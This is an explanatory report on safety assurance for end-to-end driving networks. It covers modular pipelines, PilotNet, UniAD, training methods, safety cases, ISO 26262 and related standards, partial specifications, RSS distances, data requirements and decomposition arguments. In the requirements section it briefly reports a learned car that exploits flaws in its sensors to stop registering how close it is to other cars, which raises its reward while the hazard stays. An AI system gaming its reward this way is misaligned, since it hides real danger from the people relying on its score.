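# Assuring end-to-end driving networks: requirements, metrics and safety cases

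## What an end-to-end driving network is, and what a safety case is

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network, or a set of networks trained as one, that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a planned path or commands for the steering and brakes. It replaces a chain of separate programs that each do one job. Most automotive safety methods still depend on such a chain. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Writers of safety cases usually break a system into parts and argue about each one, but an end-to-end network has fewer parts to argue about.

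### The modular pipeline

In the older design, the modular pipeline, four programs run one after another, many times a second. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 30 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right, moving at 5 metres per second. Prediction uses that list to estimate where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning combines these forecasts with a map and a route to choose the car's path and its speed at each point. Control converts these into a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting.

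The lists, forecasts and paths that the programs pass to each other are the interfaces. They are readable because people chose their format. An engineer can write down what perception must deliver (for example, every pedestrian within 50 metres, located to within half a metre), test perception against labelled recordings, and work out after a crash which program went wrong.

Interfaces also lose information. For example, an entry that gives only a pedestrian's position and speed cannot record that she is looking at her phone. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that developers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that prediction may produce forecasts the planner cannot use.

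A modular pipeline can still contain many neural networks. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall, chief executive of the London company Wayve, says that established developers use deep learning for perception and perhaps for every other component, but keep hand-built interfaces between the components and rely heavily on high-definition maps.

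### Four meanings of "end-to-end"

Guan and colleagues call "end-to-end" an "overloaded" term. They count a system as end-to-end when its developers optimise the whole policy, meaning the learned mapping from driving inputs to driving outputs, with driving itself as the final objective. At least four designs fit that description, and they differ a good deal in what an outside assessor can inspect.

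In the narrowest sense, an end-to-end driving network turns pixels into steering. Its forerunner is ALVINN, a very small network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989 and that steered a vehicle on public roads. The chip maker NVIDIA returned to the idea with a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition that slides small filters across a picture to detect local patterns such as edges. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) calls the system DAVE-2. It is better known as PilotNet, the name used in NVIDIA's follow-up paper, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017).

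PilotNet has nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable weights. The first layer normalises the image by a fixed rule. The next five are convolutional, three with 5×5 filters and two with 3×3 filters, and were designed to pick out features of the scene. The last three are fully connected and were intended to act as the steering controller. They output a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A right turn with a 50-metre radius gives 0.02, the same turn to the left gives −0.02, and a straight road, where r would be infinite, gives 0. The output does not include speed or braking.

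The training data came from about 72 hours of human driving, most of it on roads in New Jersey. The team mounted three cameras behind the windscreen and recorded the driver's steering from the car's internal data network. They kept only the stretches where the driver was following a lane, sampled them at ten frames a second, and included extra frames from bends so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight. Competent drivers rarely leave the middle of the lane, so the recordings held few examples of how to get back to it. The team made more examples from the side cameras' images and from shifted and rotated versions, which approximated the view from a badly placed car. They labelled each image with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. On the road, the network needed only the centre camera. It steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive, excluding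 lane changes and turns from one road to another.

PilotNet was trained on steering data, without labelled road edges, but the activations in its first two layers traced the outline of an unpaved road. Bojarski and colleagues took this as a sign that steering data alone was enough for the network to learn useful road detectors. They also acknowledged that the layers that extract features cannot be cleanly separated from the layers that steer, so an engineer who wants to test PilotNet's "perception" has no obvious place to do it.

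A second design keeps the modules but trains them together. The standard example is UniAD, a research system from 2023. It has modules for detecting and tracking objects, mapping the road, predicting movement and forecasting which patches of ground will be occupied, followed by a planner. The modules pass learned vectors to one another instead of the hand-specified lists used in a modular pipeline. They still produce human-readable objects and maps, which this report calls intermediate outputs. Guan and colleagues regard UniAD as a turning point because its designers organised detection and prediction around the final plan instead of treating them as goals in their own right.

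Other networks output a path, or trajectory, which is a series of points that the car should reach at set times over the next few seconds. A conventional controller then works out the steering and braking needed to follow it. A path is easier to assess than a steering angle because an engineer or a second program can check it against a map of obstacles before the car moves. This design overlaps with the others. UniAD also outputs a path, and a system called TCP, which Guan and colleagues cite, predicts both a path and the control commands.

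The newest family is vision-language-action models, which drive and also produce text. Developers usually start with a model already trained on large amounts of images and text, then train it further on driving. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a research model of this general type named EMMA, built on Google's Gemini. Vanhoucke's slides in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* show that EMMA takes in camera images and text, including a routing command such as "turn left" and a record of the car's recent motion, and outputs future waypoints. Wayve's LINGO-2 explains its driving in words while it drives. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Wayve had tried it in a simulator and on public roads.

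### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Most of these networks begin with imitation learning, training on recordings of an expert driver. Let $o_i$ be the sensor data at one moment, $y_i$ what the expert did next, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy, with adjustable weights $\theta$. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the task as a search for the weights that minimize the average error over $N$ examples:
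$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$
Here $L$ measures the gap between the expert's action and the network's. For PilotNet it was the squared difference between their values of 1/r. The formula treats each moment separately, but in driving each action affects what the car sees next. A small steering error moves the car slightly off line, the next image looks a little less like the recordings, and the next error tends to be larger. PilotNet's shifted images were an early remedy for this drift. A low average error can also hide bad driving, since two paths may be equally close to the expert's even if one involves needless hard braking.

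Reinforcement learning trains the policy by scoring its driving, so it does not need to know what an expert would do at every moment. The policy drives, usually in simulation, and collects a reward $r_t$ at each time step $t$. The total reward for a stretch of driving $\tau$ might be $R(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers commonly build the reward from things a computer can measure, such as collisions, leaving the road, time to collision, progress and smoothness. Yang and colleagues point out that such fixed rules often miss the social side of driving, for instance whether a car gave way at the right moment, and some developers add a second model, trained on human preferences, to judge it. In the work they survey, reinforcement learning mostly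 refines a network that can already drive by imitation, often with a penalty for straying too far from the original policy. The network can practise recovering from its own mistakes, but the result depends on the reward and on how closely the simulator resembles real roads.

### Supervised and driverless operation

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. An ODD might include daylight driving on city streets below 50 kilometres an hour but exclude snow. It often has geographic limits too. For example, when Wayve and the ride-hailing company Uber opened their London service in September 2026, riders could travel anywhere in the city except to airports, according to Wayve (2026).

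SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and two of them matter most here. At level 2 the system steers and controls the speed while a human driver watches the road and must step in whenever necessary. At level 4 the system does all of the driving within its ODD, and if something goes wrong it must bring the car to a safe state without help from anyone inside. (At level 3 a person may look away but has to take over on request.)

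A system's automation level indicates who is responsible, not how skilled the system is. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting the company's request for European approval, stresses this distinction and explains that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is level 2 because its design leaves the driver responsible for supervising, however many manoeuvres the software can perform. A safety case for a level 2 system can count the driver as one of its protections if there is evidence that drivers pay attention. A level 4 safety case cannot rely on that protection, and a good record under supervision does not prove that the system is safe without it, because the humans may have prevented some crashes.

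### What Tesla, Wayve and Waymo say they use

Tesla describes the core of its system as a camera-based neural network that learned by imitating safe human driving, and says that the "driving trajectory" comes from a continuous probabilistic optimisation. It cites this as one reason the system does not fit regulations written for deterministic, rule-based software. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in October 2025 that "gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs", as Teslarati reported. Gradients are the correction signals sent backwards through a network during training, so he was describing a system whose stages all learn together. The two statements leave it unclear whether the last learned output is a path or a set of commands.

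Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve's approach, which it calls AV2.0, also replaces the stack of components with one end-to-end network. He agreed with his interviewer's summary of sensor inputs, motion output and a very large neural net in between, "at a very simple level". He added that more data alone would not make the system safe, and that the architecture has to allow for a safety case. Wayve's driving engine does more than map sensor inputs directly to motion. It produces a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it, according to a July 2026 Reuters story carried by TimesLIVE.

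Waymo trains end to end but rejects the pure version, in which a network has no human-defined intermediate outputs and no separate check on its commands. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose components exchange learned vectors and are trained end to end, much as in UniAD. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout. One part fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained with Gemini, handles rare situations such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. A decoder combines the two and generates the car's trajectory, and Waymo improves the result with reinforcement learning in simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, and calls an independent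 on-board validation layer "non-negotiable" for level 4.

The companies disagree about whether hand-written constraints help. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems fall short of the company's "safety bar" at the scale of Waymo's fleet. Kendall thinks attempts to combine a rule-based stack with a learned one often get "the worst of both worlds", and his colleagues argue that rules become brittle in unusual situations that nobody wrote a rule for. Both sides have a stake in the answer. Axios observed that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour the company with the longest record. Siddartha Khastgir, professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, would not say which technology was safer when Reuters asked him.

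### What a safety case contains

Safety cases are older than self-driving cars. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to argue to a regulator that an installation is safe before they may run it. A safety case has to explain why the test results, taken together, support its conclusion, so test reports alone are not enough. It is usually structured as a tree, with a claim about the whole system at the top, narrower sub-claims that would together establish it below, and the evidence for each sub-claim at the bottom. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, and whoever writes the case must either answer it or accept it as remaining risk.

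Take an invented level 4 shuttle that runs on a few city streets in daylight. One small branch of its safety case might look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within its ODD, the shuttle poses an acceptably low risk to people on marked crossings. |
| Sub-claim 1 | The shuttle gives way to people on crossings. |
| Evidence for 1 | 3,000 simulated crossings without a failure, plus track tests with dummies. |
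| Sub-claim 2 | The shuttle does not carry passengers outside its ODD. |
| Evidence for 2 | Tests of the function that ends service at dusk or in snow. |
| Defeater of 1 | Every simulated pedestrian was an adult walking at a steady pace. |

A shuttle that failed once in 1,000 crossings would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. The 3,000 clean runs therefore support, with roughly 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in 1,000. That inference holds only if the runs were independent of one another and resembled real crossings. The defeater, that a child may run out from between two parked vans, casts doubt on the resemblance. The developer could simulate such children and rerun the tests, remove streets with roadside parking from the ODD, or accept the risk openly and give reasons. If the new tests reveal failures and the team retrains the network,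 the retraining creates a new defeater, because the 3,000 clean runs tested the old weights.

The second doubt is about the number itself. A fleet that meets people on 1,000 crossings a day could fail to give way once a day and still be consistent with the simulation result. The safety case would need much stronger evidence, or an argument that most of these failures do no harm.

Wayve is gathering this kind of evidence in London, where trained operators supervise the first rides. In *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London* (Ziady, 2026), Kaity Fischer, Wayve's vice president of operations, says the supervised period lets the company "build a safety case" before it removes the operators.

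### The main standards

Five documents come up repeatedly in work on driving systems. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic equipment. Developers who follow it carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which they list hazardous events, rate each one and set a safety goal for it. They then write requirements that they can trace from those goals down to hardware and software.

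ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, such as when low sun blinds a working camera. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from situations they have not yet discovered.

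ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies this thinking to AI components in road vehicles. It requires safety requirements for the component and for its training and test data, and an argument, maintained throughout the component's life, that the component meets them. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the whole automated driving system at levels 3 and 4, with guidance on safe design, testing and monitoring after release.

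UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the complete autonomous product and lists the topics the case must address. It sets no pass mark for driving performance and prescribes no architecture, so a developer may try to satisfy it with a modular pipeline or a single network.

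## Requirements: what can be written down for a network that only outputs driving

A safety requirement states what a system must do, in terms that an engineer can trace to a hazard and that a test could show to be unmet. An example is "On a dry road, from any speed up to 50 kilometres an hour, the car shall stop before it reaches a person standing in its lane." The hazard is hitting a pedestrian, and a track test could show that a car fails the requirement. "The car shall drive safely" does not qualify, because no test could settle whether a car meets it.

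An end-to-end network's training objective and dataset are not enough to serve as its requirements, because the objective ranks networks by an average and sets no limit on any single case. In an invented set of 10,000 recorded moments, ten show someone stepping into the road. Network A has an error of 0.01 on the ordinary moments and 1 on the other ten, so it averages 0.011. Network B has an error of 0.012 on every moment, so training favours A even though A ignores pedestrians.

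Rewards have the same weakness. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes a car that loses points for driving too close to others. The car learns to exploit flaws in its sensors so that it no longer registers how close it is, which improves its score but leaves the hazard in place.

### The specification argument

ISO 26262 arranges software development as a V. Engineers work down the left side, refining safety goals into technical requirements and then into a specification for each software component. They then work up the right side, testing each level against its specification. Salay and colleagues, citing earlier work by Spanfelner and others, note that this arrangement assumes complete specifications. If engineers have fully specified a component's behaviour, they can check every refinement against the level above it, and a reader of the safety case can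 trace a piece of software back to the hazard it is meant to control.

A training set breaks this chain because it is a finite list of examples with no guarantee that they are typical, whereas a specification covers every input of a given kind, including inputs nobody has seen. Training does not verify the network either. At best it makes the network correct on the examples, so a good fit to them is not independent evidence that the network is correct.

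Another objection is that some functions may be impossible to specify, and more and better data would not fully answer it. Nobody can write a complete rule for what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image. People seem to learn such categories partly from rules and partly from examples, which is why developers turned to machine learning for perception.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated what share of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 still apply to machine-learned components, weighting each method by the strength of the recommendation. About half still apply to a component that people can interpret but that has no specification (50% for verification, 52% for testing). If the component has a specification but nobody can interpret it, 97% of the testing methods still apply but only 26% of the verification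 methods, which include inspections and walkthroughs of the design. Salay and Czarnecki did not score a component that lacks a complete specification and also cannot be interpreted, which is the case for a pure end-to-end network.

The argument also counts against modular pipelines, since nearly all of them use neural networks to recognise pedestrians. But in a modular pipeline, engineers can keep the part they cannot specify within perception and write ordinary requirements for the rest, such as how hard to brake for an object at a given distance. A pure end-to-end network uses the same weights to recognise pedestrians and to decide how hard to brake, so engineers cannot separate the two in this way.

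### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki propose giving up on complete specifications and requiring the strongest partial one available, together with a separate specification for the data. They write a partial specification as a constraint on a function $F$ that turns inputs $I$ into outputs, using a precondition and a postcondition:
$$\forall I:\quad I \models pre \;\Rightarrow\; (I, F(I)) \models post$$
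Whenever an input meets the precondition, the input and its output together must meet the postcondition. A partial specification permits one or more outputs for each legal input, while a complete one permits exactly one.

In their pedestrian examples, being less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall is a necessary condition, so a detector that labels something taller as a pedestrian is almost certainly wrong. Having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, is a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, since it leaves out a person in a wheelchair. Another kind of constraint is an invariant, a change to the input that should not change the output. If $g$ shifts the picture one pixel to the right, then $F(g(I)) = F(I)$, because the shift does not affect whether the picture shows a pedestrian.

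Developers can use such constraints to screen training data, penalise violations during training, check the finished network and catch faults while it runs. But they face what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. The sufficient condition defines "pedestrian" using "leg", "arm" and "head", and nobody can fully specify those in pixels either.

Work of this kind has mostly dealt with components. Salay and Czarnecki assume that machine learning implements individual components and set end-to-end systems aside. A white paper from the University of York (2022) does the same, and Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components*, also addresses components. But the definition of a partial specification does not restrict it to components, so one can try it on PilotNet, whose single output is 1/r.

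Some constraints are still easy to write, such as a limit on sideways acceleration in a bend, which is the speed squared times 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn. At 20 metres per second with a limit of 3 m/s², 1/r must stay between −0.0075 and 0.0075, which rules out any turn with a radius below about 133 metres. A program can check this without knowing what is in the image. A symmetry constraint is harder to write. Mirroring the image should reverse the sign of the steering, but on a two-way road the mirrored image puts the car on the wrong side, where the right response may be to move over. The constraint therefore needs a precondition about the type of road, which PilotNet does not output.

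The method cannot handle pedestrians on its own. "If a person is in the lane, slow down" is a good partial specification, but its precondition refers to a person, and the network's only input is pixels. An engineer can enforce it only where something else, such as a human label, a simulator or another sensor, indicates that a person is there.

### One hazard in two architectures

Suppose the hazard is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, traced this hazard all the way down to numbers. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead, a neural network decides from the camera image whether an object is a pedestrian, and a simple program applies the brakes. The system-level requirement is that SMIRK shall brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is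 imminent. From it the team derived requirements for the neural network, which apply once the radar estimates that the car will reach an object in less than four seconds:

| Property | Requirement for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres |
| Miss rate | At most 7% within 50 metres |
| False alarms | At most 0.1% per image within 80 metres |
| Consistency | In 99% of runs of five images, no pedestrian goes undetected in more than one |
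| Position | Within 50 centimetres of the true position |
| Speed | At least ten images a second |

Numbers like these let engineers calculate the stopping margin before anyone drives the car. Consider a car moving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary person 80 metres ahead. Five images at ten a second take half a second, in which the car travels 10 metres. Braking at 8 m/s² takes another 25 metres, which leaves a margin of 45 metres. If a cheaper camera halved the image rate, the car would travel 20 metres during the five images, and the margin would fall to 35 metres.

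The requirements also check one another. If a detector missed 7% of images at random, about 4% of its five-image runs would contain two or more misses, and it would fail the consistency requirement. It would have to miss only about 3% to pass. (Real misses tend to cluster, because whatever hides a person in one image usually hides them in the next. That makes a direct test of consistency more useful than the average miss rate.)

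Engineers cannot apply these numbers to a pure end-to-end network, because it does not report whether it has detected anyone or at what distance. They can only set requirements on the vehicle, for example that the car shall stop short of a person in its path in at least 9,999 of every 10,000 encounters where stopping was physically possible. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a failure, each one a complete drive up to a pedestrian in simulation or on a track. By contrast, testers can score a detector on stored images and reuse them for the next detector.

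Faults are also harder to diagnose. When the car stops too late for a pedestrian, the network may have failed to respond to them, responded late, or treated them as if they would wait at the kerb. These faults need different fixes, but the braking record looks much the same for each.

However, modular pipelines are harder to diagnose than their diagrams suggest. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports seven interviews with 19 practitioners, seven of whom raised problems with traceability. One practitioner said that when a system misses its targets, it is hard to find the module at fault, and that modules that work individually can behave strangely in combination.

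The end-to-end network also avoids a difficulty in the modular argument. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, point out that safety cases for driving systems set requirements for the whole system, while safety cases for perception set them for the component, and that the argument connecting the two is often absent. Without that argument, there is no reason to accept a 7% miss rate as safe enough for the car when the right figure might be 5% or 10%. For SMIRK, for example, Borg and colleagues adapted their performance targets from an earlier study of pedestrian detection and took the 93% from a worked example in the guidance they followed, rather than calculating these figures from a tolerable number of collisions. A requirement on the vehicle needs no such argument, because it concerns the harm directly.

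### Behaviour rules and the RSS distance

Developers who cannot write requirements for a network's parts can still write rules for how the car behaves. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published in 2017. Its rule for following another car gives the smallest gap from which the rear car can always avoid a collision, provided that both cars stay within stated limits:
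$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$
Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes a worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it responds and then brakes at $b_{\min}$, the least braking the rule assumes. The first two terms of the sum are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

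Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ of 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ of 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, which is roughly two seconds of travel. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum falls to 22 metres. A requirement to "comply with RSS" therefore means little until the developer states and justifies the parameters.

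This is a proper requirement because a test can show that the car has broken it, and it controls a specific hazard, a rear-end collision. It also applies to any driving system, whatever its internal design. The rear car's wheel sensors measure its own speed, and most of the other values are set in advance, but checking the requirement also takes the gap and the speed of the car in front. UniAD, which reports the objects it detects, could supply those two values, but PilotNet could not.

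In simulation, the position of every object is known, so developers can check any network against the rule. On the road they need a second source of object positions, such as a lidar with its own detection software, and errors in that source affect the result. In the example above, overestimating the front car's speed by 1 metre per second lowers the calculated minimum distance by about 2.6 metres. To use RSS as a filter on the network's proposals while it drives, the developer would need this second source on every car.

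### Requirements on the data

Developers can also write requirements for the training data. One might be that the training set shall include at least 2,000 night-time crossings in rain, 200 of them by children. Anyone with access to suitably labelled data can check this by counting them. ISO/PAS 8800 sets out safety properties for datasets. The review *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts existing datasets by these properties and by how much of an ODD they cover, including weather, time of day, geography and traffic complexity.

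The University of Warwick and Wayve have turned the idea into a scoring method called OASISS (ODD-based AI Safety In autonomouS Systems). It has three steps, according to the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025):

1. Completeness: whether the training and test data cover both the ODD and the conditions the car is likely to meet anyway. A system that is not designed for snow but will operate in London, where it occasionally snows, should still have snowy scenarios in its data.
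2. Representativeness: whether situations appear in the data about as often as they do in the area of deployment. For a rainy city, the assessor compares the rain in the dataset with the local pattern of rainfall.
3. Acceptability: where the data fall short, the developer may argue, with evidence, that the system is still safe to operate.

The snow example shows an advantage over just listing the ODD, because a car can meet weather it wasn't designed for. The representativeness step is harder to apply to rare dangers. Suppose a child runs in front of a car once in every 200,000 kilometres of city driving. A perfectly representative dataset of a million kilometres would contain five such events, which is very little to learn from. Salay and Czarnecki noted more generally that even a representative training set may contain too few of the cases that matter most for safety. PilotNet's developers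 deliberately made their data less representative by adding extra frames from bends. A data requirement for a safety case probably needs both a representative sample, for estimating how often the system fails, and an enriched one, for training and for testing rare hazards.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from Warwick and Wayve, show where such a score would go in a safety case in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. They apply their template to AV2.0, Wayve's end-to-end system. The evidence for the requirements phase begins with documents that define the ODD, the vehicle's behaviour and customer needs. Engineers refine these into prioritised requirements and check, for example, that they are consistent and complete and that each expresses a single need. An OASISS scoring report then serves as evidence about the data, while a traceability matrix and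 change logs record how the requirements develop. The template lists the documents a developer should have but sets no threshold for the OASISS score.

Even an excellent score is indirect evidence, because it shows only that the network had the opportunity to learn about children at night. Only a test of its driving can show whether it did.

### Hazards from data collection to deployment

Data requirements don't settle which data matter, and hazard analysis is the usual way to find out. Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats a system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. The analyst lists losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that are missing, wrong, badly timed or applied for the wrong length of time. The usual version treats an end-to-end network as one controller in a car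 that is already on the road. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to five stages of the network's life, from designing scenarios and preparing data through training and verification to deployment. It also covers the perception, navigation and planning modules inside the network.

They applied it to a level 3 system for motorway driving and listed four losses, six hazards and 14 representative unsafe control actions. Eight of the 14 could lead to the car failing to keep a safe distance from other road users, which is the hazard that RSS addresses. Many of these actions occur long before anyone drives the car. In the first stage, for instance, developers may leave out scenarios where vehicles weave across each other at motorway junctions. In the training stage, they may reward fast cruising so heavily that the network merges unsafely. In verification, an evaluator may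 score emergency manoeuvres too highly.

The analysis traces one hazard, getting too close to another vehicle, back to the training objective. The car gets too close because the planning module predicts a lane change badly, possibly because the loss function, the error measure that training minimises, gives too little weight to lane-change prediction. The resulting requirement is to redesign the loss function to improve those predictions at high speed. A reviewer can then question the training objective and link it to a hazard.

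But many of the resulting requirements are not yet testable. "Redesign the loss function" and "optimize the network architecture" specify what engineers should work on but set no threshold for when the work is done. Kou and colleagues also considered only networks with modules, and they analyzed a design without reporting driving results to show that following the requirements makes a car safer. The three unsafe control actions that involve training separate modules would not obviously apply to a pure end-to-end network. Most of the other 11 concern data, the overall objective, validation or deployment, so the analysis would still cover many of the same topics, in somewhat less detail.

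### When two correct requirements conflict

Vehicle-level requirements specify how the car must behave, which can be tested without specifying how the network produces that behaviour. This works well when there is one rule and one hazard. But SMIRK's single requirement already contains two demands, since the car must brake if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent and must not brake otherwise. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated "ghost braking", hard braking for no good reason, as slightly less severe but almost uncontrollable, because the driver cannot counteract it. Making the detector more sensitive reduces the risk of missing a pedestrian but increases the risk of ghost braking. A driverless car has no driver to brake for a missed pedestrian, so the ratings that guided SMIRK's compromise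 would no longer hold.

The RSS distance produces a conflict even when perception is perfect. Imagine two requirements for a motorway car:

- If the gap to the car ahead falls below the RSS minimum, restore it as quickly as braking at 4 m/s² allows.
- Do not brake hard unless a collision is less than four seconds away at current speeds.

The first rule is sensible because the car ahead may brake suddenly, and the second because hard braking endangers whoever is behind. If another driver pulls in 25 metres ahead, with both cars travelling at 20 metres per second, the gap is shorter than the 40.4-metre minimum given by the parameters used earlier, so the first rule requires firm braking. But the second rule forbids it, because the gap is not closing and the cars would never collide at their current speeds, so the car cannot obey both rules.

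Firm braking would restore the RSS distance in about 0.7 seconds. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² would take about 2.3 seconds, during which the car would be exposed if the driver ahead braked hard. Both times are this short because the minimum distance shrinks as the rear car slows. Gentle braking is probably better with a lorry close behind, and firm braking with a queue of stopped traffic ahead. The full RSS model has further rules about which car must respond after a cut-in, and any set of vehicle-level requirements needs something similar, such as an order of priority or a permitted recovery time. Applying these rules requires more facts about the surrounding traffic, including what is behind the car, and a tester has to get them from another source because the network outputs only driving.

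In a modular pipeline, engineers can write the priority between hazards into the planner and review it there. An end-to-end network learns it from the recorded drivers' habits or from the weights in its reward, where a choice between two hazards can look like routine tuning. Borg and colleagues faced a small version of this problem when choosing among trained versions of their detector. Their ranking formula set the balance between missed pedestrians and false alarms, and they concluded that the whole team had to agree on the formula.

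## Decomposition: why the safety argument loses its usual parts

To divide a safety argument, engineers usually give each component a share of the safety goal, test each component against its share, and argue that if every share holds, the goal holds too. This is decomposition by architecture: the argument has the same parts as the machine. (A safety case can also follow the stages of development, from data collection to release.)

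### How the shares add up

Suppose a car has two components, a detector and a braking system, and the goal is that it fails to stop for a pedestrian in at most 10 of 100,000 encounters. Engineers might allow the detector 8 of those failures and the brakes 2. The car fails if either component fails, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the two failure rates, whether or not the failures are related. The car therefore meets the goal if both components stay within their allowances and those allowances cover every way the car can fail. For example, a detection that comes too late for the brakes has to count as a detector failure.

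Redundant components are different because the system fails only if all of them fail. Suppose a car has two detectors, each of which misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and brakes if either one sees the pedestrian. Under the independence assumption, a miss by one detector doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, so both miss only one pedestrian in a million. If the two detectors always miss the same pedestrians, the second adds nothing and the combined miss rate stays at one in 1,000.

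*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) works through a fuller example, in which a car drives at constant speed along a straight road and must brake for stationary objects that sometimes block it. The goal is fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. The car meets this goal if road statistics show fewer than one object per 100 kilometres and tests show that it fails to notice in time how close an object is in fewer than one approach in 1,000, because the collision rate is the product of the two rates. If each rate is known with 95% confidence, the conclusion holds with at least 90% confidence, because either rate could be wrong.

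The car estimates its distance from an object several times during an approach, but successive images look alike, so an error in one estimate is likely to recur in the next. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore didn't treat the estimates as independent and counted only the most reliable one. If three estimates are each wrong one time in ten, their rule gives a failure rate of one in ten, whereas assuming independence would give one in 1,000.

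Even with this caution, decomposition greatly reduces testing. For a stricter goal of one collision per million kilometres, they calculated that about 16,000 detection samples and 26,500 kilometres of road observations would probably be enough for 90% confidence, if the true rates were half the permitted ones. Testing the finished car instead would take about 2.3 million kilometres of driving without a collision. Engineers can also reuse parts of the argument. If they change the camera, they repeat the detection tests but keep the count of objects on the road.

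### The argument that an end-to-end network has no units

Salay and colleagues argued in 2017 that end-to-end learning makes this kind of decomposition impossible. Their argument has four steps:

1. ISO 26262 describes software as a hierarchy of components, down to units that a team can develop separately. The hierarchy helps human assessors understand a complex system, and it lets engineers build a formal analysis of the whole from analyses of the parts.
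2. A network like PilotNet skips the usual components, such as lane detection and path planning. It does have layers and connections, but Salay and colleagues regard these as generic machinery for running whatever the training produces.
3. An analyst might still find groups of artificial neurons that act as a lane detector. Nobody designed them, though. They emerged during training.
4. Retraining on slightly different data can rearrange this structure arbitrarily. Even the same data may produce a different network, because training can settle on any of several solutions that behave alike but differ greatly inside.

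They conclude that the unit level "no longer exists". An engineer then has nothing to which to assign a share of the safety goal.

The fourth step has the least support. Salay and colleagues did not test experimentally how far a network's internal lane detector moves during retraining. The step also matters less than it first appears to. Retraining the pedestrian detector in a modular pipeline changes its weights too, but the safety argument still holds because the detector outputs a list of pedestrians that engineers can check against a maximum miss rate. Decomposition needs a stable boundary at which to measure, even if the components behind it change. UniAD has such boundaries because its designers fixed what each module outputs, although the objects in those outputs may not match what the planner relies on. PilotNet has none, so an analyst would have to find one inside the network and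 check after every retraining that it was still there.

### The 2017 recommendation and later standards

Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end use of machine learning. In their conclusion, they went further and asked that the standard allow machine learning only at the component level.

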